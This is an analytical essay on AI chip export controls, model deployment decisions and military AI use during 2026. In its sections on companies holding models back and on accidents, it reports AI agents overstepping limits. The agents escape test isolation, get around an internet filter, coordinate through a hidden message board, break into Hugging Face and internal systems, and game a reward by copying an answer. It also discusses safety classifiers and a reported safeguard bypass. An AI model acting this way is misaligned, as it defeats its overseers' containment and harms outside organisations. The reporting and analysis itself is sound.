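The controls may give defenders only a few extra months. A rough calculation suggests that they account for two to three and a half months of China's general lag in AI. If that is right and the same holds for hacking, defenders who fix 100 flaws a month could fix 200 to 350 more in that time. That is a real benefit, but each new frontier model starts the process again, so defenders have to keep up the pace indefinitely.

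A few extra months to prepare defenses would probably help less in biology than in software. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers within days, but building vaccine factories or improving ventilation in public buildings takes years.

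## How much depends on those who already hold the chips and the models?

Several times in 2026, a company or a government changed who could use the strongest AI models without changing how many chips anyone had. Some of these decisions took effect within hours, but most lasted only weeks, and OpenAI paused its training only after its models had broken into another company's systems.

### Companies that held models back

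Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are a clear example of what a developer's decisions about use can change, because both are the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released both on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small number of partners could use it, for defending computer systems.

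Anthropic had been stricter in April with an earlier version, Claude Mythos Preview. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the company initially gave that model only to selected partners so that they could repair important software. The general public had to wait about two months for Fable 5, which is roughly the low end of the delay that chip controls seem to have imposed on Chinese developers. The two delays affected different people, but Anthropic could impose the public's wait by its own decision alone.

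Anthropic used part of the wait to improve its safeguards, moving staff from other teams to double the number of people working on them. The most important safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block the reply when they detect a dangerous request. Classifiers can miss dangerous requests and block harmless ones, so Anthropic set them to block many requests that are probably harmless. A user who slightly tricks a classifier will then usually get only harmless help. This setting also makes Fable 5 refuse some ordinary programming work.

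Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* claims that testers, including UK AISI, spent thousands of hours trying to defeat these safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic expects somebody to find one eventually.

OpenAI showed restraint after an accident in July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face. The company stopped some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused this training for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Six days later, it began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, to customers. It gave only a small group of testers access to the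 model's full hacking abilities and made the public version refuse advanced hacking requests.

The next pause was broader. By 25 September OpenAI had said it was pausing training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) linked the pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around a filter on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Reuters.

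OpenAI was free to decide whether to take these steps. Outsiders learned the reasons for them largely from the company, so they could not easily judge whether a two-week pause was long enough.

### Published weights

A company can reverse any of those decisions the next day, but it cannot take back weights that others have downloaded. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the full weights by 27 July, as Woodward and Rogoyski note. It could still have changed its mind during those eleven days. On 23 July, British and American government testers reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks, but Moonshot published the weights anyway. DeepSeek had published the weights of V4 Pro in April. No government has been able to withdraw either model from the people who have downloaded it.

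The Chinese government had a chance to intervene earlier. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that every public-facing AI service in China has to pass a security assessment and register before launch, and that more than 700 models had done so by the end of 2025. Whatever the assessment covered, it did not stop a model with considerable hacking ability from becoming freely available.

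Chip controls may even encourage companies to publish their models' weights. Moonshot had too few chips to accept new subscribers after K3's launch, but a company in that position can still win users by letting them run the model on their own hardware. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the controls pushed Chinese companies to build a cheap, open alternative and give it away. A chip shortage can't be the whole explanation, since Meta published the weights of its Llama models without facing any export ban. But if it is part of the explanation, the controls have made misuse easier, presumably without their designers intending it.

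### The June 2026 directive

Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government forced it to withdraw them. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government had learned of their report. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had only about 90 minutes to separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

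On 26 June the Commerce Department let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites reports that there were about 100 of them. The department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Chip rules usually work much more slowly. The AI Diffusion Rule gave companies four months to comply with most of its requirements, and officials accepted comments throughout that period, according to Hogan Lovells.

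| Measure | Time allowed before compliance | Immediate effect | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | About 90 minutes | All users worldwide lost both models | Government lifted it after 18 days |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | 122 days for most requirements | None on chips already in use | BIS abandoned it in May 2025 |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | 90 days for data centres already serving Chinese customers | New supplies to covered data centres need a licence | Grace period still running in December |

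A chip control can also stop new sales quickly, as the H20 restriction did in April 2025. But customers could keep using the H20s they already had, whereas the June order ended access for people in the middle of using the models.

The order was fast partly because it bypassed the usual procedure. It was an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS impose a licence requirement on one company in confidence. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and were not legally required to (S&P Global, 2026). In a letter of 18 June, members of the House of Representatives called the order a significant new application of export law (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

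Its legal basis was also weak. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But someone who uses a hosted model receives its answers but not its weights, so it's unclear what the company has released. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software is not an export.

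The government could answer that access to a model amounts to a release, because a foreign company can copy much of the model's ability through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts this argument. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the regulations do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the order.

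It is also unclear whether the order made anyone safer. When Anthropic repeated the tests in Amazon's report, it found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws. Every model it tried could produce the one working exploit, including Kimi K2.7, whose weights anyone can download. If that is right, attackers lost almost nothing, while the defenders using Mythos 5 lost their best tool for two weeks. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But the government had learned that a safeguard on a very powerful model had failed within days of launch, and it could not yet know how serious the failure was.

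The order did have lasting effects on Anthropic. The company trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported trick more than 99 per cent of the time, though the classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards.

The White House got a similar result from OpenAI just by asking. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it shared with the government. It objected to making such arrangements permanent, Gold reports. An informal request is even faster than an order, but a company can refuse it, and nobody can easily challenge it in court.

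The government can also restrict hosted models only if it can give orders to the companies that run them. The day after Anthropic switched off its models, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which any business could download and run itself. Graylin and Rosenwasser see the release as a response to the government's order. Z.ai could not have trained the model overnight, so the order could have affected only the timing or marketing of the release.

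They are more convincing about the longer-term harm. A foreign business that has lost an American model without warning has a good reason to keep an open-weight one in reserve. Chinese open-weight models already accounted for about 61 per cent of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, up from under 2 per cent in late 2024. That rise took well over a year, so an 18-day order cannot explain much of it, and OpenRouter's customers may be unusually willing to switch models. Still, each further such order would give users abroad another reason to choose a model that the US government cannot switch off.

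### Accidents at well-supplied companies

In July 2026 the danger came from companies that had plenty of chips but failed to contain their own tests. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of agents, models that work through long tasks by themselves. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, it had reduced the agents' safeguards and believed the test environment was isolated. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

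OpenAI had warnings before the Hugging Face attack. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* dates the behaviour behind it to more than two months earlier. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a team saw an agent using a software-storage tool as a message board in late May, and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the board to move through the network, but the people on call decided the test could continue.

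The agents later exploited an unknown flaw in the storage tool to get onto the internet. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI identified its own models as responsible five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. In the meantime, on 19 July, agents began breaking into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could eventually read 956 stored secrets.

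OpenAI's training may have taught the agents to behave this way. During one run, agents increasingly exploited weaknesses in their environment when their normal tools failed, and some were rewarded for it. One agent that had to recreate a program broke into the original, copied the answer and received the reward for success.

Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found similar accidents, in which six runs had led to break-ins at three real organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left some test machines connected.

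One model attacked a real company that had the same web address as its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and the package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. A research model scanned around 9,000 targets and broke into a company's application, then stopped after identifying the company as real. The earliest break-ins dated from April, and nobody noticed the problem for about three months. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it began the review.

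More or fewer chips in China would not have changed any of this. The controls are meant to keep advanced AI away from dangerous people, but American companies with legal access to everything they needed did this damage by mistake. Someone at OpenAI needed to stop a test on 27 June, and someone at Anthropic needed to check a network connection. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that much of the near-term risk comes from how organisations deploy and contain their models.

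The companies and outside observers disagree about how much to blame the models. Woodward and Rogoyski think that saying the models had "gone rogue" excuses the people who switched off the safeguards and failed to isolate the tests. OpenAI concluded that its incident was as much a failure of alignment (getting agents to behave as their developers want) as of security. Anthropic considers its own incidents mainly operational failures, because its models had false information about where they were. Better isolation would have helped in every case. But if OpenAI is right, it also has to change how it trains its models, because a sufficiently capable agent may escape any environment people build.

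Supporters of limits on compute can reply that only a company with enormous amounts of it could have caused the worst of these incidents. An unreleased research model did most of the damage at Hugging Face, and nobody without a very large cluster could have trained it. Compute also limits how many runs a company can do, and therefore how many accidents it should expect. In Anthropic's figures, 6 of 141,006 runs caused a break-in, or about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, a company with a tenth of the chips could do about a tenth as many runs and would expect a tenth as many break-ins.

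The reply is right about scale, but by the same arithmetic, containment matters more. Halving the number of chips would halve N. Closing the faulty internet connection would have cut p almost to zero in these tests, however many runs Anthropic did, and would have taken very little to do.

The advantage of size is also temporary. Anthropic's models got in by exploiting weak passwords and other simple mistakes, and Kimi K3, running on a few dozen rented chips, can already attack weakly defended networks. Its developer, Moonshot, warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions when its instructions are ambiguous. A small company that tested K3 on a badly isolated machine could therefore cause an accident like Anthropic's. A limit on compute could have prevented the accidents of July 2026 only if it had applied to American companies, which export controls allow to buy as many chips as they can afford.

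### Does a lead in chips make restraint affordable?

Decisions about use are vulnerable to competition, because a company that holds back may lose customers to one that doesn't. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy it would not pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

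Anthropic has still stopped some activities since then. Besides halting its hacking tests in July, it paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks that summer, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). These steps came after the break-ins and were much narrower than the pause it had once promised.

Chip controls could keep foreign competitors further behind and so make restraint easier for the leading AI developers. Graylin and Rosenwasser recall that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind argued at the World Economic Forum that they could not slow down because China would not. A developer that is far enough ahead can pause to test a model or repair its safeguards and still be ahead when it resumes.

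If a leader pauses while its rival keeps going at the same pace, its lead shrinks by the length of the pause. The controls seem to account for two to three and a half months of the American lead, which could cover between four and seven two-week pauses like OpenAI's in August. After that, the lead gained from the controls would be gone unless the leader could win it back.

A leader with more chips could probably win back some of the lead it loses during a pause. If it keeps adding chips during the pause, it can restart with a larger cluster. It loses the research it would have done, but it keeps its hardware advantage. A leader that holds back a release while it continues training gives up even less of its technical lead, although it loses revenue. Holding back the release may also slow rivals down, because they cannot train on the answers of an unreleased model.

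The main difficulty is that export controls do nothing to slow American competitors. The lead on the Artificial Analysis index passed from Anthropic to Google and back within a few weeks that autumn. A company that paused alone for a month could easily fall behind an American rival that has all the chips it wants. Under the standard Anthropic adopted in February, a six-month lead over China would not be a reason for Anthropic to pause if Google or OpenAI was level with it.

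It is also uncertain how hard China is racing. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that Beijing discouraged its own companies from buying the H200, although it was better than the Chinese chips available to them. They take this as a sign that China is not pursuing the most capable AI above all else, in which case American companies could be more cautious even without chip controls. But a government that expects a long contest may well accept weaker chips now to build up its own industry. The large requests for export licences also suggest that Chinese developers wanted these chips more than their government did.

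Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) questions whether a lead in chips is worth much. It argues that strict chip controls make sense if superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all mental work, is only a few years away, because the first country to reach it could gain a permanent advantage. If AI is improving slowly, the controls mostly cost American companies sales. The article judged in February that progress had reached a plateau, which looked wrong by April, when the hacking ability of the best models jumped. Its conditional argument still holds, but it implies that companies are least willing to pause for even a month when progress is fast and a pause would be most useful, because that is also when a lead is most valuable.

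A lead over China would therefore do much more for safety if all the leading American companies had to follow the same limits. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei endorsed mandatory testing before release, with government power to block unsafe models. Such a law would protect a cautious company from its American rivals, and chip controls would give all the American companies some protection from Chinese ones. President Trump's executive order that month created only a voluntary process, so a company that joins still has to worry about competitors that don't.

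## Do armed forces gain more from computing power or from how they organise its use?

On the public evidence, armed forces have so far gained more from how they organise their use of AI than from how many chips they have. Most of their known uses run on modest hardware, and the results have depended on the data, the people who check the output and the rules for acting on it. Hacking and large-scale video analysis may be exceptions, because an army with more chips can do more of both.

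### Research on weapons and organisation

Stephen Biddle's *Military Power*, a 2004 study of land warfare, argues that how an army uses its forces usually matters more than how many weapons it has or how modern they are. In his account, skilled attackers move in small, dispersed units that use cover and supporting fire, while skilled defenders arrange their positions in depth and hold troops in reserve.

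Biddle tested this in three ways. In statistics on twentieth-century wars, the size of each side's population, economy and army predicted the winner only slightly better than a coin toss. He also studied battles whose results differed from what numbers and equipment would predict. In July 1944, for example, a British force with far more tanks and aircraft failed to break through deep German defences near Caen. Finally, he reran a tank battle from the 1991 Gulf War in a military simulation. The Americans won the real battle with very few losses, but when the simulated Iraqis avoided mistakes such as badly prepared positions, American losses rose steeply, although the equipment was unchanged.

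Critics can object that a historian who knows which side won will easily find skill on that side, and that nobody can count skill as objectively as tanks. The theory is about land battles between regular armies, so it may not apply to hacking. Biddle still gives technology a role, concluding that better weapons are most effective against an enemy who makes mistakes. If AI works the same way, extra compute would help a well-organised army most.

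Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) explains why some forces adopt an innovation and others don't by how much money it requires and how much an organisation has to change to use it. Aircraft carriers required a lot of both. Britain built the first ones, but the American and Japanese navies went further in learning to use them for massed air attacks, and most countries never tried. Suicide bombing costs little, yet some older groups with settled methods, such as the Provisional IRA, did not take it up.

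Horowitz has only a few innovations to compare, and he infers an organisation's ability to change from indirect signs such as its age. His theory also gives money a large role, so chip controls could work by raising costs. Training a frontier model is expensive, like building a carrier fleet, but running a downloaded model is much cheaper.

In their 2022 article *Prediction and Judgment*, Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay treat AI as an inexpensive way of making predictions, such as whether an object in a photograph is a tank. A prediction is useful only if the data are good and someone has judged what to do about each possible answer. An army can safely automate tasks such as ordering spare parts, where the data are reliable and the goals are clear. If the goals are clear but the data are poor, automation is premature. If the data are good but the goals are disputed, people and machines have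 to share the work. If the data are poor and the goals are disputed, people should decide.

The article relies mostly on economic theory and examples, and it predates ChatGPT. Newer models can interpret vague instructions and weigh competing aims, so they may take over some of the judgement that the article reserves for people, though a commander still has to decide how many mistakes are acceptable.

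Jeffrey Ding argues more broadly in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a country gains most from a general-purpose technology by spreading it through its whole economy, even if another country invents more of it. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States pulled ahead economically. Ding credits the large supply of American mechanical engineers, who brought better machine tools into many industries. He finds a similar pattern in Britain's industrial revolution and in Japan's failure to overtake the United States in the computer age.

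These changes took decades, and a war could end long before such an advantage had any effect. Spreading AI also requires compute, because every office that adopts a model adds to the demand for inference. A chip shortage could therefore slow the spread that Ding considers decisive.

### Choosing targets in Iran and Gaza

The Maven Smart System, run by Palantir, is the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, citing the BBC, reports that analysts use Maven to go through satellite images and drone footage. It says the data then went to Anthropic's Claude and other language models, which helped to identify possible targets and prepare one-page reports for senior officers. In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026), the Pentagon's AI chief says that by September 2026 Maven had also replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems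 for analysing data. This leaves analysts with fewer programs to compare information across, an advantage that has little to do with chips.

The United States struck 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of its 2026 war against Iran, or about 340 a day, according to White House figures in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *How AI-enabled Targeting Could Intensify Global Arms Competition*. Planning probably did not limit the number of strikes. Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* reports that Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, claims planning 1,000 strikes used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. At that speed, one planner could have prepared all 13,000 strikes in 52 hours. Even if Sankar is exaggerating tenfold, a small team could have kept up. Further gains would then require more weapons,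 better intelligence or faster checking.

Faster planning makes it more important to check the targets. Planning 1,000 strikes in four hours leaves about 14 seconds for each, so somebody else has to examine the targets properly. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers identified tanks correctly 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven, whose accuracy fell below 30 per cent in snow. Newer versions may be much better, but Maven's lower accuracy in snow is the kind of data problem that Goldfarb and Lindsay warn about.

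The US military insists that people make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, but their review can still fail. Bloomberg reported that an American strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab killed at least 123 children, and that military staff had relied too heavily on Maven's AI. According to Clubic, Sankar disputes this explanation, considers human error likely and refers to an official report that has not yet appeared. Neither explanation involves a shortage of computing power.

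Israel's war in Gaza provides more detail about the rules, though from a disputed source. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in *+972 Magazine* based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said a system called Lavender rated how likely each person in Gaza was to be a militant and marked as many as 37,000 people. They said the army accepted the system after a sample check found it right about 90 per cent of the time, and that officers often spent only about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. In the first weeks of the war, according to the officers, the rules allowed an attack on a junior militant to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians.

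The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for comparing intelligence sources and said that analysts examined each target independently. The officers spoke anonymously, and outsiders cannot see the records that could show whose account is correct.

If the officers' account is right, a 10 per cent error rate on a list of 37,000 people would mean that about 3,700 were wrongly marked. Ten officers spending 20 seconds on each name could review the whole list in less than three working days, but they would need about 230 if they spent half an hour on each. Better software might have reduced the errors, but commanders chose to accept that error rate, the short review and the number of civilian deaths. With the same computers and stricter rules, the army would probably have attacked fewer people and made fewer mistakes.

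### What the Chinese military buys and uses

Public records suggest that Chinese military units want American chips, sometimes in very small numbers. *Silicon Twist*, a 2022 study by Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined purchases from 2020. The researchers could identify 97 individual AI chips, nearly all designed by American companies. Reuters found that the demand continued after the export controls began. One military unit in Wuxi requested three Nvidia A100 chips in October 2023 and one H100 in January 2024.

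These records may understate the total, because China presumably keeps its most sensitive purchases secret, including those for any large military computing centre. The small orders do show how hard enforcement is, since a control that stops shipments of 10,000 chips may still miss a parcel of three. The US government has also approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to companies that the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies.

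Chinese military researchers can avoid much of the cost of training by starting from open-weight models. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had adapted a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama into ChatBIT, a military intelligence tool. They trained it further on about 100,000 military dialogue records. At 16 bits each, the parameters take up 26 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a single A100.

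By October 2025 interest had moved to DeepSeek. Reuters found about a dozen military tenders that year mentioning its models. The state-owned arms maker Norinco had presented a vehicle that used DeepSeek and could drive itself at 50 kilometres an hour. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. The university has not shown that the assessments were any good. Turning a tender or a prototype into a system that troops can rely on in combat also takes much more work.

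Chinese experts seem to worry at least as much about organisation as about computing power. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a 2024 CSET study by Sam Bresnick, reviewed 64 articles in Chinese defence journals. The experts doubted that the armed forces had good enough data, sensors and networks, and some questioned whether commanders could trust AI systems at all. More chips would not fix most of these weaknesses. Experts who want bigger budgets have a reason to complain, but Goldfarb and Lindsay would predict the same weaknesses.

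The American armed forces have similar trouble despite having far better access to chips. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites a 2025 report by government auditors on the Pentagon's programme to connect sensors and commanders across all its forces. The auditors recommended that the Pentagon develop a way to guide its investments and measure its progress.

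The American controls were originally meant to keep China from modernising its armed forces. That aim is harder to achieve because a military unit can use DeepSeek's or Moonshot's models as soon as the companies publish the weights.

### Uses that need many chips

A rough calculation helps to separate uses that need little computing power from those that need a lot. At the speed SemiAnalysis measured with Kimi K3, one B200 chip processes about 340 million tokens a day. Suppose a language model reads intelligence and writes a file on each of 340 targets a day, as many as the United States struck in Iran. Suppose also that a video model turns each frame into 250 tokens and processes them at the same speed.

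| Use | Assumption | B200 chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| Target files | 340 a day, 1 million tokens each | 1 |
| Target files | 340 a day, 100 million tokens each | 100 |
| Watching 10,000 video feeds | 1 frame a second | 630 |
| Watching 10,000 video feeds | 30 frames a second | 19,000 |

Kimi K3 needs about 16 B200s just to hold its weights, so the first job would leave even the smallest installation that can run the model mostly idle. The last job would use more than 1 per cent of all the compute available to Chinese companies. In practice, an army would save chips by using small specialised models to pick out the few frames worth a closer look. Ukraine's experience suggests that such models can run on the drone itself.

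Even so, the table supports part of the case for treating compute as a military resource. An army that can watch every feed continuously may notice a missile launcher that another army misses because it checks only some frames. A smaller country might not be able to afford 19,000 chips, or to buy them during a crisis.

Hacking is a stronger example, because more chips allow more attempts without more ammunition. Defenders also use compute to search their own software for flaws, so a state with more compute could have an advantage in both attack and defence. Pentagon officials valued this ability. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, called Anthropic's Mythos model "a separate national security moment" because of its skill at finding software flaws, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). One of the BBC's sources claimed that Pentagon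 staff used Mythos models even during the department's dispute with the company.

An army that depends on models like Mythos also depends indirectly on the compute used to train them. If leading in hacking requires the newest model, a six-month lag could matter a great deal in a six-week war.

Simulation is a less certain example. More chips let planners test more versions of a battle, or train drones in more virtual conditions, but the results are only as good as the simulation. Fujimoto and Benz describe an experiment in which researchers had five language models play national leaders in a simulated crisis. All five tended to escalate, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. Running that simulation a million times would give a precise estimate of how the models behave, but real governments may behave quite differently.

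In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), James Fearon argues that even a very large lead in AI might not enable a country to destroy an enemy's nuclear arsenal. The attacker would have to destroy nearly all the weapons at once, with a plan that nobody can rehearse under real conditions. The opponent can use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect its systems from outside networks. Fearon therefore doubts that even AI as capable as people at most tasks would make it safe to invade a nuclear-armed rival. In the same volume, Karl Mueller warns that leaders might still attack first if they wrongly believed a rival was close to being able to destroy their nuclear weapons.

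### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US Department of Defense stopped using one of the strongest AI models available to it, for reasons unrelated to a shortage of chips. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account, much of it based on statements by Anthropic's staff that the government did not dispute.

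American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its models. The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those against using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI made possible.

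Both limits were written terms that Anthropic could not enforce technically, and it could not see directly how the military was using the model. The Pentagon objected to them mainly on principle. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department. On 24 February he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use an emergency production law to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

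Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase them out. The war with Iran began the next day, and the military kept using Claude in it.

The department had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the courts reached opposite conclusions. In August the California court ruled one designation unlawful and found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism. The judge pointed out that officials had continued to negotiate with the company while calling it a danger.

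On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found that Anthropic could influence the model through training and updates, and that the law did not require malicious intent, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The dissenting judge wrote that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

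The government's position is partly reasonable. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, which summarises its brief supporting the government, argues that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. An officer can hardly stop mid-operation to ask whether a contract permits the next step. But the department could have dealt with this by choosing another supplier, which even the California judge agreed it was free to do. The law firm also asks whether the ruling would cover a logistics company that refused to send staff into a war zone without protection.

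Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. The same day, Michael said on television that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. He complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which would be much broader limits than the two the court described.

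Replacing Claude took longer than planned. In September Michael claimed all work on Maven had moved to other models "months ago", according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026). When the Pentagon confirmed in early October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, the BBC's sources said Claude had been in use until the previous week, including in operations against Iran. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* also quotes Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, who thinks the delay shows how hard it is to remove a model already part of a larger system.

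The military did find substitutes, however. Sankar said that it now relies on models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight ones such as Nvidia's Nemotron, and that the change did not disrupt operations. His company runs Maven, so he would be unlikely to admit to any disruption. But the department evidently thought it could manage without Claude, even during a war.

One of the replacements comes with similar limits. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The public does not know how the two companies' contracts compare in detail. The dispute may have been more about who would make the final decision about these two uses than about the uses themselves.

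The terms of use therefore decided which company supplied the American military, but they did not deprive it of a capable model. One company's refusal would have mattered more if no other company had a comparable model. Only a few companies can train such a model, partly because of the compute it takes, so scarce compute makes each developer's terms matter more. Open-weight models reduce developers' influence, since an army that runs Nvidia's Nemotron on its own computers does not need the company's continued consent.

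## What did earlier restrictions on weapons materials and supercomputers achieve?

Earlier supply restrictions usually made weapons programmes slower and more expensive, but they rarely stopped a determined and well-organised government. They worked best when the few suppliers cooperated and buyers had no good substitute. American controls on supercomputers met those conditions for most of the Cold War. These controls became much less effective in the 1990s, when ordinary computers became fast enough for most military work.

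### Supercomputers in the Cold War

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up a committee, CoCom, to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet bloc. Until the mid-1980s, American companies needed government approval to sell almost any computer to a communist country. In *Building on the Basics* (1995), Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart judged that this policy had worked better than anyone could reasonably have expected. They knew of few cases in which a hostile country had secretly obtained a Western supercomputer and put it to use.

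Successful smugglers would have tried to stay unknown, but the computers that communist countries built themselves also suggest a real shortage of fast machines. The Elbrus-2, the fastest computer that Soviet factories produced in series, appeared in the mid-1980s and could perform 94 million calculations a second. The American Cray-1, which Chinese engineers had begun trying to match in 1978, could perform 160 million.

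Export controls were only part of the reason Soviet computing lagged. The Soviet chip industry was weak, and Soviet engineers were better at designing unusual computers than at building usable ones. With free access to the market, though, the Soviet Union could have made up for these weaknesses by buying foreign computers. The US government sometimes allowed such purchases. The Ford administration let an American company sell large computers to the Soviet oil and gas industries, but the Carter and Reagan administrations cancelled several similar sales.

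The policy also depended on other suppliers. Japanese companies became serious competitors in the early 1980s, and a buyer refused by Cray could have gone to them if the American and Japanese governments had not agreed in 1984 to control supercomputer exports together.

### The interval test

By 1995 the Soviet Union had collapsed and fast computers were much easier to buy. The US Commerce and Defense departments sponsored a study by Goodman and two colleagues on whether controls on supercomputers still made sense. The researchers argued that such controls make sense only if important military problems require very fast computers, hostile countries have the skill to work on those problems, and sellers and officials can keep track of the machines.

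They turned these conditions into a test with two limits. The lower limit is the performance of the fastest computer that the target country can get anyway, by building it or by buying a model that nobody can track. Some dangerous uses may need more performance than that, and the upper limit is what the least demanding of them needs. A threshold between the two limits is enforceable and denies the target computers it needs for those uses. Officials can't enforce a lower threshold, and a higher one lets through computers fast enough for at least one of those uses. If no dangerous use needs more than the lower limit, no threshold is worth having.

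Limits on supercomputers were set in Mtops, or millions of theoretical operations per second. An H100 chip performs about 200,000 times as many operations per second as a 5,000-Mtops computer, although at lower precision.

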